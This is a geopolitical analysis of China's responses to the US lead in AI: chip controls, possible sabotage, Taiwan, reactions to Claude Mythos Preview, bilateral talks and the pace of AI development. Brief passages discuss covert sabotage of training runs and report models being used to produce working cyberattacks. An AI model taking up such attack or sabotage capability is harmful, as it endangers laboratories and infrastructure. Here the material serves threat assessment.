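Beijing's restrictions on buying Nvidia's H200 look less like coercion, because they also leave Chinese laboratories without the chips. Trump may have strengthened the case for self-reliance in November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that he suggested the United States could sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

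### Sabotage and armed force

There is no known public evidence that China has damaged an American laboratory's models, corrupted its training runs or attacked its data centres, or that it has moved military forces because of the AI gap.

The absence of public evidence is a better sign that China has not used force than that it has not carried out sabotage. Nobody could hide a missile strike on a data centre, but a corrupted training run might look like an ordinary fault, and a laboratory that discovered the truth might keep quiet. If an analyst thought there was a 20% chance that China had already sabotaged an American laboratory, and that one such operation in three would have become public by now, hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 14%.

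China has people who could attempt an attack on an AI developer. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, mentions leaked documents that appear to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in neighbouring countries. He also reports Anthropic's finding that a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates in Hunan, used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product. The first case suggests that the state is preparing for cyberattacks, and the second shows how accessible the skills have become, but neither involves an attack on an AI developer.

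### Taiwan and its chip factories

American AI depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so China might turn against the island if it were losing the AI race. Denying the chips to American laboratories would be a more plausible aim than capturing the factories, which rely on foreign supplies.

A war that stopped American compute growth but left China's untouched might let China catch up. Parrack estimates that the US has nine times as much compute as China. If each country would normally double its compute every year, such a war would reduce the ratio to 9 to 2 after one year and 9 to 4 after two, and China would draw level in a little over three years.

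These assumptions heavily favour China. TSMC makes some chips outside Taiwan, and Chinese chip factories would also lose foreign supplies. American laboratories would keep the chips they had already installed, so if Beijing feared a breakthrough within months, a blockade would probably come too late to prevent it.

Another argument is that American AI might make Taiwan easier to defend, which would give Beijing a reason to attack before that happened. This is the commitment problem applied to Taiwan. A Chinese military plan with a timetable tied to AI would be good evidence for this argument, but no such plan is publicly known. Armed forces also take years to absorb new technology, so Beijing's window to attack might close slowly.

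Export controls could matter in a different way, because China can no longer buy the best chips made in Taiwan and would probably lose less than before if the factories there stopped working. But this effect comes from the controls and would exist even if the capability gap were small. Lost chips would also be only a small part of China's losses in a war.

These arguments are conjecture about Chinese motives. Beijing claimed Taiwan long before large AI models existed. When Xi met Trump in November, he raised AI and Taiwan as separate subjects, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A large AI gap might affect when or how China acted against Taiwan, but there is no evidence yet that it has.

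### The reaction to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* reports that Anthropic employees with no formal security training could ask the model in the evening to find a way to break into a system remotely, and have a complete, working attack the next morning. Anthropic did not put the model on sale. Its Project Glasswing gave selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, a chance to repair their software first, but excluded Chinese companies.

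Mythos is the closest thing so far to a test of how Beijing responds to a widening gap, because it was a sudden American advance that everyone could see and that was directly relevant to China's security.

Few Chinese commentators doubted that the advance was real. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, which translates several reactions, describes the mood in the Chinese technology press as slightly grudging respect. Founder Park, an outlet for entrepreneurs, worried that if companies stopped selling their best models, laboratories that had fallen behind could no longer distil them and would struggle even to find out how they worked. It said the belief that Chinese companies would soon catch up was an illusion left over from the past few years.

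IDC's analysts in China had a more immediate concern. Mythos had found serious flaws in software that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use. Members of Project Glasswing could learn about the flaws and fix them quickly, while Chinese companies would have to find them themselves and stay exposed for longer.

One Chinese response was to ask for the model. At a closed meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access, and the staff refused. American officials told The New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

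Chinese organisations also began building their own tools. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that by late June, security firms and elite universities were developing AI agents and training specialists for both defence and attack. The security company 360 then released a fast tool for finding flaws, but only to partners in a domestic alliance. It had apparently copied both a dangerous Anthropic product and the way Anthropic released it. *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品* (Chen, Zhao and Yu, 2026), a note for the consultancy Gartner, warns that companies in China outside the alliance now face exclusion twice over.

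Chinese laboratories may have become more secretive too. In the spring, Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, told members of parliament that several Chinese suppliers had stopped updating models they used to publish openly. She thought they might be continuing the work in secret, according to Investor.bg's *Китай може би вече разработва свой Mythos*, which relays a Politico report. Her inference is reasonable but uncertain, because a company can also stop publishing a model to sell it.

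By August, officials in Beijing feared that the United States could use Mythos and similar models as weapons, people familiar with their thinking told Bloomberg. The officials also wanted to know why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes. The same people, quoted in The Business Times, said Beijing was not preparing immediate action against American AI developers but was drawing up options, such as sanctions or a restricted-entity listing, in case Washington first took measures against Chinese AI companies. Martin notes that even the state security minister, Chen Yixin, did not claim in his September article that anyone had used Mythos against China.

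Many American players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise had favoured sabotage after a similar advance by China. Chinese intelligence services may have faced a milder version of the same choice between using a capability and losing it, since any flaw Project Glasswing repaired could have been one they relied on. Public figures do not clearly show that they rushed to use what they had. Reports of software flaws reached record levels after June, but by mid-September nobody had observed a proportionate rise in cyberattacks. This is only modest evidence of restraint, because espionage is harder to count.

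The test was also limited because Chinese officials could reasonably have expected from the start that the lead would be temporary. Z.AI claimed to have matched Mythos about four months after Anthropic announced it. China might have reacted differently to a lead its officials thought was permanent.

### Talks with Washington and a new world body

Beijing kept asking for talks during these disputes. When the commerce ministry rejected the distillation charges, it said in its statement that the two presidents had agreed to a government dialogue on AI and that China was willing to take part. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, and their governments agreed on the dialogue and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

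According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue would cover how to evaluate advanced models before release and how to preserve human control, and would include a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Bessent did not say whether the channel was working yet. Even if it is, Beijing might not use it in an emergency. Mint reports that the Pentagon called its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis, and they declined the call.

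Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The account did not mention chips. The White House had not published its own account by the next day, so the American version comes only from remarks by Trump and Bessent, including Trump's claim to have agreed on joint guardrails. That claim need not contradict his opposition to global regulation, since a deal with Xi would involve no other country.

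China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 founding members, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, as countries of the Global South. The United States is not a member, so the organisation cannot restrain the laboratories that lead the race. But it could help Beijing compete as well as cooperate, by shaping technical rules and finding users for Chinese models.

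Beijing may undermine that effort. It has considered limiting foreign access to leading Chinese models, which would make them less attractive to the countries China is courting.

### Refusing to slow down

China is interested in talks but not in slowing down. *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques*, by Hall, Pan and Baptista, reports that Chinese researchers and state media objected that the slowdown Amodei proposed could preserve the American lead.

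On 17 September, Huawei's Eric Xu said that Chinese developers might not be advanced enough to perceive the risks that American companies described, and that they "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too. He added that China had to balance development against managing risk. Huawei sells the equipment that faster development would need, so he had a commercial reason to encourage it.

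Still, Xu's remarks indicate how a senior Chinese executive sees the gap. He assumed that China was behind and suggested that perhaps only the American companies knew how good their models were. He treated this as a reason to work faster and did not describe it as a danger to China.

Chinese officials have acknowledged the risks of going faster. The day after Chen's article appeared, the internet regulator released a new version of its AI safety framework, which identifies loss of control as a core risk and warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend". The framework is guidance, not law, so companies can still follow Xu's advice.

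### The gap or the controls

China's countermeasures might be responses to American restrictions rather than to the capability gap itself. Comparing each one with the event that preceded it helps a little in distinguishing the two explanations.

| Date | American advance or action | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to spring 2024 | Better models and tighter chip controls | Pressure and support for Chinese developers |
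| September to October 2025 | New export restrictions | Tighter rare-earth rules, which Beijing then suspended |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | A request for access, then rival tools |
| June 2026 | Pentagon list of Chinese firms | Export controls on two American companies |
| July 2026 | Threat of sanctions over distillation | Warning of "all necessary measures" |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad | Threat of countermeasures |

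Each act or threat of economic coercion in the table followed an American measure against China. In the two rows that include an American technical advance, Beijing mainly tried to catch up. If the gap alone drove China to coercion, China would probably have retaliated in some way after Mythos, but no one has reported that it did.

These are only six cases, and Beijing has a diplomatic interest in presenting anything it does as a response. But the July exchange fits especially poorly with the claim that a wider gap provokes China. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, and Beijing then threatened to respond. A narrower gap led to that confrontation because Washington felt threatened.

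The gap and the controls are hard to separate fully. Washington restricts chips partly to keep China behind, and a White House spokesperson said in the summer that the administration was working "to widen the gap between America and the rest of the world". Chinese leaders may well see the two as a single policy. Even with Mythos, IDC's analysts and Chinese officials complained about being shut out, so it was not a pure case of a capability gap.

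A wider gap could also make existing restrictions harder for China to accept. Being unable to buy a chip matters little if the models trained on it are only slightly better than Chinese ones. If those models could run a laboratory or break into a power grid, Beijing might find the same restriction intolerable and could retaliate even if Washington had done nothing new. China's behaviour so far provides little evidence about this, because the gap has stayed fairly small.

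### Which kind of different race the record fits

Some of the three explanations behind the different race thesis fit this record better than others. A simple preference for adoption would explain China's work with developing countries and its decision not to retaliate over Mythos. It would not explain why government agencies called one company from ten different offices in a month, which shows that the government clearly cared about being behind.

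A chip shortage fits China's record best, since it would explain the alleged distillation, the underground purchases and the anger when Washington restricted renting chips abroad. The main action it doesn't explain is Beijing's refusal of the H200. Much of the copying may also reflect the companies' ambitions more than the government's.

If the third explanation is right and China doubts today's methods, it would stay calm and then suddenly reverse course, and the events of 2023 and 2024 look a little like that. Officials first responded to ChatGPT with rules on deepfakes and censorship, and began their push for Chinese models more than a year later. They reacted faster to Mythos, but they did not need to believe in AGI to do so. Neither episode led to anything like a crash programme for AGI. A reversal on that scale would probably take an American advance that Chinese companies had no hope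 of matching within months, and Beijing has not yet had to respond to one.
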